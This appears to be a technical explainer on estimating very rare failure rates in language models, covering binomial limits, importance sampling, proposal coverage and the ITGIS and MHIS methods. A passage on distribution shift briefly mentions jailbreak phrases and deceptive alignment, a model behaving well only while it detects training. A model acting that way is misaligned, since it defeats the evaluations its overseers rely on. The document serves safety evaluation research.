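# Importance Sampling and Heuristic Estimators for Rare Failures in Language Models

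## Why rare failures cannot be measured by counting them

Importance sampling and heuristic estimators are two families of methods for estimating how often a language model fails when the failure is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. A developer might want to know how often a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon, or how often a coding assistant writes a command that wipes a disk. A few thousand test runs are enough to estimate a failure rate of one in fifty. If the rate is one in ten million, the same runs will almost certainly show no failures, and the developer couldn't tell that rate from one in ten billion.

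### The quantity to estimate

Software splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. To produce a response, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards tokens with higher logits, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output.

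An input distribution is a rule for drawing inputs at random. A log of user queries can serve as one, and so can a program that strings tokens together according to their frequency in English. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, also defines a distribution. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post by Mark Xu for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains that a team that has never found a failing input may still be following a procedure with some small probability of finding one.

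Let p be the input distribution, M the model, and C a test that returns 1 if an output has the property in question and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from p.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this task low probability estimation when P is too small for random sampling to detect. A computer has to be able to check the property, which is less restrictive than it seems. To formalise "the model writes buggy code", they suggest asking GPT-4 whether the output has bugs and counting every answer that ends in "YES". However, the measured failure rate depends on the choice of test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three nested definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful responses, the next adds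 any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

### What naive sampling costs

Naive sampling draws n inputs from p, runs the model on each, and uses the fraction that fail as the estimate P̂. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is P, but any single estimate can differ from P because of sampling noise. If the runs are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of P̂ is √(P(1−P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(nP) for small P.

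The expected number of failures is nP, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on this number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, however many samples that takes. The table gives figures for several values of P. Its middle column uses 65,536 samples (2¹⁶), the budget that Wu and Hilton allowed each of their estimators.

| True probability P | Chance of at least one failure in 65,536 samples | Samples needed for a 10% relative error |
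|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | nearly 100% | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 48% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.65% | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.007% | 10¹¹ |

At P = 10⁻⁷, more than 99 in 100 testers who each draw 65,536 samples would estimate zero. Most of the rest would see one failure and report 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 150 times too high. The average over all testers is correct, but no single estimate is close to the true value. As Wu and Hilton observe, a sample mean that is almost always 0 cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They chose their budget so that naive sampling would almost never give a positive estimate for target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. This holds for most of that range, but at 10⁻⁵ nearly half of all attempts would give a positive estimate.

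Brute-force sampling is sometimes possible for small models, but it is infeasible for a full-sized chatbot. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to obtain the reference probabilities for their experiments. Their models had only one to four layers, and each run produced one token. A chatbot writes whole responses, and a second model must then judge each one.

A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability is P, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1−P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger P would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995)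 recommends this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons, who tend to read zero complications in a small series of operations as proof of safety.

For 65,536 runs without a failure, the bound is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering it to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million runs without a failure. More cautious bounds require more runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. After n runs with no failures, its upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) at confidence level 1 − α, or about 5.3/n at 99% confidence. The lower end is 0 until the first failure appears. In the paper's worked example, with one prompt and one model, sampling at temperature 0.7 produced no harmful responses, so the lower end stayed at 0. Sampling at temperature 1.0 produced four, and the interval rose sharply.

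Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire once the figure enters a later prediction or decision, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose that P is 10⁻⁷ and a service handles a billion queries a day. The expected number of failures is 100 a day, but anyone who uses the bound from 65,536 runs without a failure will plan for 46,000. The bound also can't be used to compare models that pass the same test, because they all receive the same bound even if one fails a thousand times as often as another.

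### Why such small probabilities matter

One reason is that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by P, the probability that a query produces a failure. In an example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It produces one harmful output a day on average, and has about a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day.

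The Alignment Research Center is concerned with behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as an AI engineering assistant proposing a design that would cause large-scale harm, rather than with the many kinds of error for which a few failures a day are tolerable. If P is the chance of failure on a single query, the chance of at least one failure over the life of a system that answers Q queries is 1 − (1−P)^Q. A billion queries a day for three years is roughly 10¹² queries. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over that many queries requires P to be below about 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to confirm by counting failures.

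Distribution shift is the other reason, and it would matter even for a service with few users. P depends on both the model and p, so a failure may be rare only because the inputs that trigger it are rare. Suppose a model always misbehaves when a certain odd phrase is present, and the phrase appears in one test input in ten million. P is then 10⁻⁷. If somebody publishes the phrase as a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) and one user in a thousand tries it, the failure rate rises ten-thousandfold without any change in the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also makes the general point that rarity is relative to the inputs a model receives. A shift can cause failures without an attacker, since a model may have learned a goal that matches its designers' intentions on the training inputs but not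 elsewhere. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it detects signs of training.

Distribution shift also limits how useful any estimate can be. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an estimate for one fixed distribution may be highly uninformative about failures in practice. Its partial remedy is to widen the input distribution p, for example by adding noise to the training inputs, so that p gives at least some probability to the inputs that matter. This makes the estimate more relevant but harder to obtain, because a wider distribution spreads its probability more thinly and makes each realistic failing input rarer still. Many of the failing inputs in the wider distribution may also be ones that no user would ever type.

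### Random inputs and fixed prompts

Chance can enter in two places, and the research literature contains a separate line of work for each.

In the random-input setting, the inputs vary and the model is deterministic because it runs at temperature 0. One of Wu and Hilton's input distributions consists of strings of Python tokens, each drawn independently according to its frequency in Python code, with a colon always at the end. P is the probability that a token chosen in advance has the highest logit after a string drawn from this distribution. The token is harmless, but it can stand in for a failure because the model very rarely outputs it and a computer can check for it exactly.

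In the fixed-prompt setting, only the response varies. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, including one that asks how to write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. Here P is the share of responses to a single request that a judge model scores as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request at temperature 0, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

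Judge errors could account for some of that increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then drawing 10,000 samples per request would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. The Olmo figure limits how much of Llama's result false alarms can explain. If the judge errs about equally often on both models' harmless responses, they account for at most around 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. Still, the measured failure rate depends heavily on the test C once the true rate approaches the judge's error rate.

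Results do not carry over from one setting to the other, and a method that does well in one may be unusable in the other. At temperature 0, a given prompt triggers the failure either every time or never, so an estimator for random inputs must account for a vast space of possible prompts. An estimator for a fixed prompt must instead account for the many ways a response of hundreds of tokens can go wrong. The probabilities also differ. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, p(x) is a product of known token frequencies, while the probability of a sampled response is a product of the model's own next-token probabilities.

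In deployment, both the prompt and the response vary by chance, and the overall failure rate is the average of the failure probability over prompts. An average of 10⁻⁶ could mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a million tries. Sampling many responses to a few prompts would almost certainly find no failures in the first case, and would work in the second only with a very large number of samples. Testing one prompt also can't replace testing similar ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack the model, could change its probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each query elicits a given behaviour, then extrapolate to the worst queries in a much larger set.

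### Two ways around the problem

Importance sampling still counts failures, but the tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are more common than under the original distribution p, and weights each observed failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. Heuristic estimators can estimate the probability of rare failures without observing the rare failures themselves. Some fit a distribution to the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output, and estimate the probability from the tail of that distribution. Others extrapolate from failures that are common enough to observe. All of these estimators rely on an unproven modelling assumption.

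The case for heuristic estimators comes largely from the Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk. Xu imagines a catastrophe detector that fires only when the internal representation of an action is too large in 20 specific directions at once. If a researcher can identify the feature that causes this in each direction, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, then multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. No sampling scheme that draws from p could estimate a probability that small. But the multiplication assumes that the features are independent, and if they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a hundred. Xu also reports that these methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling baselines in experiments.

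Wu and Hilton then compared the two families of methods on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Importance sampling performed better, and both families outperformed naive sampling. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu added another heuristic estimator for the same task, which samples from a distribution fitted to the network's activations.

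## How importance sampling estimates a small probability

Researchers first used importance sampling to estimate small probabilities around 1950, in work on nuclear shielding (Hesterberg, 1995, *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*). The method depends on a short piece of algebra that holds for any model and any test of failure.

### The identity and its condition

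Let f(x) be 1 if input x makes the model fail and 0 otherwise. P is then the sum of p(x)f(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

P = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)],

where E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q. The tester therefore draws x₁, …, xₙ from q, runs the model on each, and computes

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), with importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

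A failing input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. In the fixed-prompt setting, the same algebra applies to responses instead of inputs.

The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is positive wherever p(x) is positive and x causes a failure. If q gives zero probability to some failing inputs, no sample can contain them, and the average of P̂ falls short of P by their probability under p. q can leave out inputs that never cause a failure. This condition is easy to satisfy but guarantees little, because a proposal meets it even if it gives a failing input a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

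### The variance and the ideal proposal

How far a single estimate strays from P depends on the variance:

Var(P̂) = (1/n) · [Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − P²].

Since q(x) is in the denominator, the largest contributions to the variance come from failing inputs that are much less likely under q than under p. Dividing the variance by P² gives the squared relative error, (w̄/P − 1)/n, where w̄ is the average importance weight of failures drawn from p. Naive sampling has w̄ = 1, so its relative error is about 1/√(nP). Improving on this requires a proposal for which w̄ is well below 1.

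The best possible proposal is p conditioned on failure:

q*(x) = p(x) f(x)/P.

Every sample from q* is a failure, and every weight is p(x)/q*(x) = P, so the variance is zero and one sample gives P exactly. But the tester can't compute the weight without knowing P, or sample from q* without knowing which inputs fail, so practical methods use an approximation to q*. Wu and Hilton tested two such methods, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), which both shift p towards inputs that raise the logit of the target token.

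### An example with eight tokens

Suppose an input consists of eight independent tokens, each of which is "A" with probability 0.1, and the model fails only when all eight are A. Then the failure probability is P = 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. With 65,536 naive samples, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 0.07%.

Now let q raise the probability of A to 0.5 at every position and shrink the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. An all-A input has probability 0.5⁸ = 1/256 under q, so 65,536 samples contain about 256 failures. Each has the weight (0.1/0.5)⁸ = 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, and

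P̂ = 256 × 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ / 65,536 = 10⁻⁸.

The number of failures varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 16, which makes the relative error about 6%. A typical run gives an estimate between 0.94 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.06 × 10⁻⁸. Naive sampling would need about 26 billion samples to get the same relative error.

Raising the proposal's probability of A further reduces the error. At 0.9 the error falls below 0.5%, and at 1 the proposal is ideal. This works only because the tester knows that all-A is the only way to fail.

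### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Suppose token B also has probability 0.1 under p, and the model also fails on all-B inputs. The true probability of failure is now 2 × 10⁻⁸. The tester doesn't know about B and keeps the same proposal. Raising A to 0.5 lowered B's probability from 0.1 to 1/18, so an all-B input has probability (1/18)⁸ under q, or about one in 11 billion. The chance that 65,536 samples include an all-B input is about 1 in 168,000.

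Almost every run therefore produces about 256 all-A failures, an estimate near 10⁻⁸ and a reported error of 6%. The estimate is half the true value, but nothing in the output indicates this. In the rare run that contains an all-B input, that input has a weight of 1.8⁸, or about 110, and the estimate jumps to 0.0017, 84,000 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because its average over all runs is exactly 2 × 10⁻⁸. Its true relative error, including the rare runs, is about 205, or 20,500%. Naive sampling with the same budget has a relative error of about 28, so the proposal is worse by this measure.

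*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage, because the proposal gives too little probability to failures that have a non-negligible share of the probability under p. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives earlier examples, in which a standard recipe for choosing q produces a higher variance than naive sampling, and sometimes an infinite one. In all of these examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and the recipe neglects the less likely ways. The paper's remedy is to give those ways explicit weight.

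A proposal that adapts to its samples can also miss part of the event. In his lectures *Monte Carlo* (2018), Owen estimates the probability that the larger of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6. He uses the cross-entropy method, which draws samples, moves the proposal towards those closest to the event, and repeats. Either variable can exceed 6, but over ten rounds of 1,000 samples the proposal moves towards large values of only one, and the estimate is about half the true value.

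### What an estimate proves

Importance sampling can easily produce an estimate that is far too low, but it rarely produces one that is far too high. The estimate P̂ is never negative and its average is the true probability P, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that P̂ exceeds kP is at most 1/k. If that probability were greater, those cases alone would push the average above P.

With k = 20, a tester who reports that P is at least P̂/20 will be wrong at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ therefore gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 95% confidence. The tester does not need to know the variance or how many ways the model can fail. The bound holds even if the proposal gives some failures zero probability, because that only lowers the average estimate. In the two-token example, the estimate is 84,000 times too high in one run in 168,000, half the maximum rate allowed by Markov's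 inequality.

The guarantee does not cover the largest of several estimates. If a tester tries ten proposals and reports the highest result, the chance that it exceeds kP can be as large as 10/k. The guarantee still holds for the average of the ten results, because the average is also unbiased.

A single failing input x also proves a lower bound on P, because P is at least p(x). This bound is strong for eight tokens, where one all-A input establishes that P is at least 10⁻⁸, but it is useless for longer inputs. A particular string of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.01, has probability 10⁻⁸⁰, so the lower bound from Markov's inequality is far more informative.

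Nothing comparable limits how far an estimate can fall below P. If q(F) is the total probability of failure under q, the chance of a zero estimate from n samples is (1 − q(F))ⁿ, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. When the estimate is zero, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on q(F), not on P. To bound P, the tester also needs a maximum weight W that no failing input can exceed, which gives P ≤ W · q(F). In the eight-token example W is 110, so a zero estimate from 65,536 samples shows only that P is below about 0.5%. The same number of naive samples without a failure would give a bound 110 times lower.

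An estimate of zero may mean that failures are extremely rare or that q rarely samples the inputs that cause them. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it fail. If the search fails, the estimate is likely to be zero whatever the value of P.

### How many samples are enough

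The number of samples required depends on how far q is from the ideal proposal. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = KL(q* ‖ q) = E_q*[log(q*(x)/q(x))],

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the necessary number of samples is roughly exp(D), provided that log(q*(x)/q(x)) stays close to its average when x is drawn from q*. With many fewer samples, P̂ will probably be too low. With many more, it will probably be close to P.

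Naive sampling uses q = p, so q*(x)/q(x) = 1/P for every failing input. This gives D = log(1/P) and exp(D) = 1/P. For the eight-token proposal with all-A as the only failure, q*(x)/q(x) is 256, so exp(D) = 256. In both cases, exp(D) is the average number of samples needed to get one failure.

The rule describes how the required number of samples grows, but it doesn't give a usable sample size. Owen calculated the constant that one of the paper's general theorems implies for 95% confidence, and found that the sample size would have to exceed 6.55 × 10¹² times the exponential of the divergence. In practice, far fewer samples are usually enough. For example, the estimate from 65,536 samples had an error of 6%.

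The simple rule doesn't apply if all-B is a second way of failing, because the log ratio is then never close to its average. In this case, q* divides its probability equally between all-A and all-B, and the ratio q*(x)/q(x) is 128 for all-A and about 5.5 billion for all-B. Averaging the logarithms gives exp(D) of about 840,000, but a sample of that size would have less than one chance in 10,000 of containing an all-B input.

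Beh and colleagues found an exact condition that covers such cases. In a sequence of problems where the failure becomes rarer, or the inputs longer, as the tester increases n, P̂/P converges to 1 if and only if q*(x)/q(x), for x drawn from q*, becomes negligible compared with n. In the example, half of all draws from q* are all-B, so n has to be much larger than 5.5 billion. Beh and colleagues also proved that a growing number of observed failures does not guarantee convergence, and the 256 all-A failures illustrate why.

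However, a good proposal can keep D bounded, so that the necessary sample size hardly depends on P. Beh and colleagues analysed a standard test case in which the inputs follow a normal distribution and failure means going beyond a distant threshold in one direction. For the best normal proposal, D approaches ½ log(2π/e), about 0.42, as P goes to zero. But if the proposal's direction stays even slightly wrong as the threshold moves further out, D grows without limit.

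Some methods, such as the cross-entropy method, choose q by minimising D directly. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the cross-entropy method on arithmetic word problems whose names and numbers vary. Failures were concentrated on a few values. On one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By sampling such values more often, Kim, Gu and colleagues reached a relative error of about 1% with up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling needed.

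Their procedure updates q using only the failures it has already sampled, so a round with no failures leaves q unchanged. Kim and colleagues reported results only for combinations of model and template with enough observed failures, and the estimated rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, the first rounds would almost certainly contain no failures. When the event is a score above a threshold, the classical version of the method lowers the threshold until some samples exceed it, then raises it again. This doesn't work for a test that returns only pass or fail, because there is no threshold to lower.

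### Why diagnostics can miss the problem

The most common check on importance weights is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. It is good at exposing some bad proposals. Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks, with random durations, takes more than 70 days. When he quadrupled the average length of every task in the proposal, 10,000 samples had an effective size of 4.9, and one sample had 43% of the weight. When he lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, 200,000 samples had an effective size of about 7,470. The estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%.

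Effective sample size depends only on the weights in the sample, so it can't reveal failures that were never sampled. In the eight-token example where all-B also counts as a failure, the observed failures all have equal weights, so their effective sample size is about 256, the maximum possible. Hesterberg recommends computing effective sample size over all samples, and also checking that the average weight is close to 1 and that a few samples do not dominate the standard error. The flawed proposal passes all three checks. The average weight is within about 3% of 1, the effective size of the whole sample is around 1,250, and the 256 failures contribute equally to the standard error. About 256 other samples contain no A, and each has a weight of 110, the same as an all-B input would have, so the weights don't show that all-B is missing.

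The estimated standard error is no more reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis used samples of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error remained fairly small in runs of up to a million samples, even where the actual error was not. They proposed checking the largest weight's average share of the total weight instead, and suggested a threshold of 1%. They also gave a counterexample, in which one point has about half the probability under p but only a tiny probability under q. The eight-token proposal passes this check too, with a share of about 0.17%.

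Repeating the experiment doesn't solve the problem either. A few hundred runs of the flawed proposal would agree closely with one another, all at half the true value. Even if P were known, the average squared relative error measured from these runs would be about 0.25. The theoretical figure is about 42,000 because it is dominated by runs that nobody is likely to see. Yang and colleagues therefore score estimators by the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. The flawed proposal would score well, at about 0.3 orders of magnitude. That score is fair if being off by a factor of two is tolerable, but a proposal could just as easily neglect a way of failing that accounts for 99% of P.

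### Bounding the weights and covering known failures

A defensive mixture limits how much a bad proposal q can increase the variance. The tester draws a fraction λ of the samples from p and the rest from q, so the combined proposal is λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x). Since this is never less than λp(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of naive sampling with the same number of samples. Hesterberg, who introduced the technique, generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues also use a defensive mixture.

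Self-normalised weights serve another purpose. Sometimes the tester can compute p or q only up to an unknown constant. Dividing the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights, instead of by n, cancels the constant:

P̃ = Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ).

Now q has to cover every input that p can produce, including those that never fail, because all of them affect the denominator. A proposal concentrated on failures covers the other inputs badly. If the eight-token proposal raises A to 0.9, the ordinary estimate of the all-A probability is accurate to within 0.5%, but the self-normalised estimate is usually several times too high. Hesterberg compared the two on a tail probability of 1%, using 40 samples from a proposal centred on the edge of the tail. The typical error was 0.26 percentage points with ordinary weights, 1.6 with naive sampling and 2.0 with self-normalised weights. Mixing 10% of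 p into the proposal reduced the self-normalised error to 0.5. Even with the best q, which makes half the samples failures, the variance of the self-normalised estimate can't approach zero.

Neither technique finds the missing failures. The table shows four proposals for the eight-token example with 65,536 samples. Both all-A and all-B count as failures, and P = 2 × 10⁻⁸. The last column gives the standard deviation of P̂ divided by P.

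| Proposal | Expected all-A failures | Expected all-B failures | Typical estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0 | 28 |
| A raised to 0.5 | 256 | 0.000006 | 10⁻⁸ | 205 |
| The same, with 10% of samples from p | 230 | 0.00007 | 10⁻⁸ | 59 |
| Half with A raised, half with B raised | 128 | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 |

The defensive mixture reduces the error from 205 to 59, but its typical estimate is still half the true probability. Its guarantee is relative to naive sampling, which is too inaccurate to be useful at this probability. The proposal in the last row, which has a separate component for each way of failing, solves the problem.

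Hesterberg did the same in a study of a power company's oil stocks, where a shortage could arise in any of three winter months or in a combination of them. A defensive mixture with a single proposal was about 12 times as efficient as naive sampling at estimating the probability of a shortage. With a separate component for each of the seven combinations of months, it was 55 times as efficient. He could list the combinations in advance because he understood how shortages arise. For a language model, a tester would have to search for the corresponding list.

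## Importance sampling over inputs: finding the prompts that trigger a rare output

Nobody can list in advance the inputs that make a language model produce a rare token. But a tester can compute the token's logit for any input, and inputs that raise this logit are better places to look. Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, build their proposal distributions on this idea. They work on random inputs of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens, and an input counts as a failure if the target token has the highest logit.

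### Tilting the input distribution

Both methods multiply the original probability of an input by an exponential factor:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T).

The score s(x) is high for inputs that favour the target token, and ∝ means that q is the right-hand side divided by its sum over all inputs. T is a positive constant, also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the model's sampling temperature. Since an exponential is never zero, q gives some probability to every input that p can produce, as an unbiased estimate requires.

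Among all distributions, this q maximises the average score minus T · KL(q ‖ p), so a larger T penalises moving away from p more heavily. At a high T, the proposal stays close to p and produces few failures. At a low T, it concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs, and any failing input with a low score becomes very unlikely to be sampled and gets a very large weight.

The earlier example with eight tokens, in which the model fails on all-A and all-B inputs, shows how sharp this trade-off can be. Suppose each A adds 3 to the score, and no other token affects it. For 65,536 samples, three values of T give these results:

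| T | Probability of A at each position | Expected all-A failures | Weight of an all-B input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3,400 | 5,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 55,000 | 8 × 10¹² |

At T = 3, a run may well contain no failures. At T = 0.5, 84% of the samples are failures, but an all-B input will practically never appear. No value of T steers the proposal toward all-B inputs, because the score does not account for them.

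### ITGIS: a score for every token at every position

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. Let M_t(x) be the target logit for input x. The gradient of M_t gives a linear estimate of how much the target logit would change if another token took the place of the one at position i. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that developers use in training, gives this estimate for every position and for all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary. The score s_i(v) of token v at position i is the average of these estimates over inputs drawn from q, and the new token distributions are

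q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

The definition is circular, because the scores depend on q and q depends on the scores. ITGIS therefore refines them together:

1. Set all scores to 0, so that q equals p.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current q. The batch's estimate of P is the sum of the importance weights of its failures, divided by 256.
3. Average the gradients over the same 256 inputs.
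4. Set each score to a moving average of the gradients from all batches so far, with each batch counting 0.9 times as much as the next one.
5. Compute the new q and return to step 2, stopping after 256 batches.

The final estimate is the plain average of the 256 batch estimates, 65,536 samples in total. The moving average smooths out noise in individual batches but still lets the scores follow the proposal as it changes. In a long run, the latest seven batches carry about half the weight in the moving average.

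ITGIS is exactly unbiased even though its proposal keeps changing. Each batch comes from a proposal that depends only on earlier batches, so the expected value of its estimate is P whatever those batches contained. A typical run can still come out slightly low, because the first batch is naive sampling and the next few may not be much better. If the first ten batches contain no failures, they lower the final average by about 4%. In expectation, this is offset by the rare runs in which an early batch does contain a failure and the estimate is far too high.

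A more serious weakness is that ITGIS scores each token separately. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Suppose each of these positions holds one of 100 equally likely tokens. Averaged over all inputs, no token is better than any other, so the scores do not push the proposal away from p, under which the two tokens match 1% of the time. If chance gives one token a small lead at one position, the gradients at the other position may favour the same token, and the proposal can drift towards that single pair. It would then produce many failures but neglect the other 99 matching pairs. A proposal that samples tokens independently can make matches common only by favouring particular tokens.

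### MHIS: a random walk over whole inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the input as a whole, using the target logit itself:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

If matching tokens raise the target logit, this proposal favours all matching pairs. However, computing q(x) exactly requires a sum over every possible input, and there is no direct way to sample from q. MHIS instead uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which constructs a random walk that visits each input x with frequency q(x) in the long run.

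The walk starts at an input drawn from p. At each step, MHIS picks a position at random and computes the gradient of the target logit there. It then draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v) · exp(g_v/T), where g_v is the gradient for that token. This gives a candidate input x′ that differs from the current input x in at most one token. Let φ(x′|x) be the probability of proposing x′ from x. MHIS computes the ratio

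r = [q(x′) φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) φ(x′|x)]

and accepts the candidate if r is at least 1, or with probability r if it is smaller. If it rejects the candidate, the walk stays where it is and counts the current input again. The unknown sum cancels out of the ratio, which leaves only token probabilities, target logits and gradients. The gradient is only an approximation, but this affects the speed of the walk and not its long-run distribution, because the acceptance step corrects for it.

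Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, each for 3,072 steps. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk as burn-in, to let the walk move away from its starting point. The remaining steps gave 65,536 samples. Including the burn-in, MHIS made 98,304 model calls, 50% more than ITGIS. The samples also contain less information than the same number of independent samples would, because successive inputs in a walk differ by at most one token.

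The importance weight of an input is p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) under p. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inverse of this weight, which contradicts its own definition of q.) Z is another name for the unknown sum, and this time it doesn't cancel. To avoid spending more samples on it, Wu and Hilton use the fact that the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) under q is 1/Z, and estimate that average from the walk. Substituting the result gives

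P̃ = Σ exp(−M_t(xⱼ)/T) f(xⱼ) / Σ exp(−M_t(xⱼ)/T),

where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the self-normalised estimate from the previous section, and it has the same weakness. The denominator depends mostly on inputs with a low target logit, which are common under p but rare under q.

MHIS is therefore not exactly unbiased, for two reasons. First, a walk of finite length follows q only approximately. To move between matching pairs, the walk has to pass through an input where the tokens don't match and the target logit is lower. A drop of 6 in the logit multiplies the acceptance ratio by about 0.07 at T = 2.24, but by about 0.0001 at T = 0.67, so at low temperatures a walk can stay near the first group of failures it finds. Second, estimating the constant would add bias even if every sample came from q exactly. The reciprocal of a noisy average is too high on average, which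 makes the estimate of Z too high on average as well.

Wu and Hilton report that the method of estimating Z makes little difference in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps. The eight-token example is an exception. At T = 1, with only all-A inputs failing and 65,536 independent draws from q, the error from the number of failures is about 1.7%, while the error from the estimated constant is about 19%. That is small for a method that may be wrong by a factor of ten. But the loss of unbiasedness also matters, because Markov's inequality turns an ITGIS estimate into a valid lower bound on P and can't do the same for an MHIS estimate unless the tester shows separately that the bias is small.

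### Choosing the temperature

Wu and Hilton tried nine values of T from 0.2 to 5, each about 1.5 times the one before. For each combination of method, model and input distribution, they chose the value that gave the lowest loss on 100 random target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The main experiment used rarer tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so they did not tune T on the test tokens. This choice relies on the assumption that a temperature that works well for fairly rare tokens also works well for much rarer ones. Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on more and rarer tokens would moderately improve both methods.

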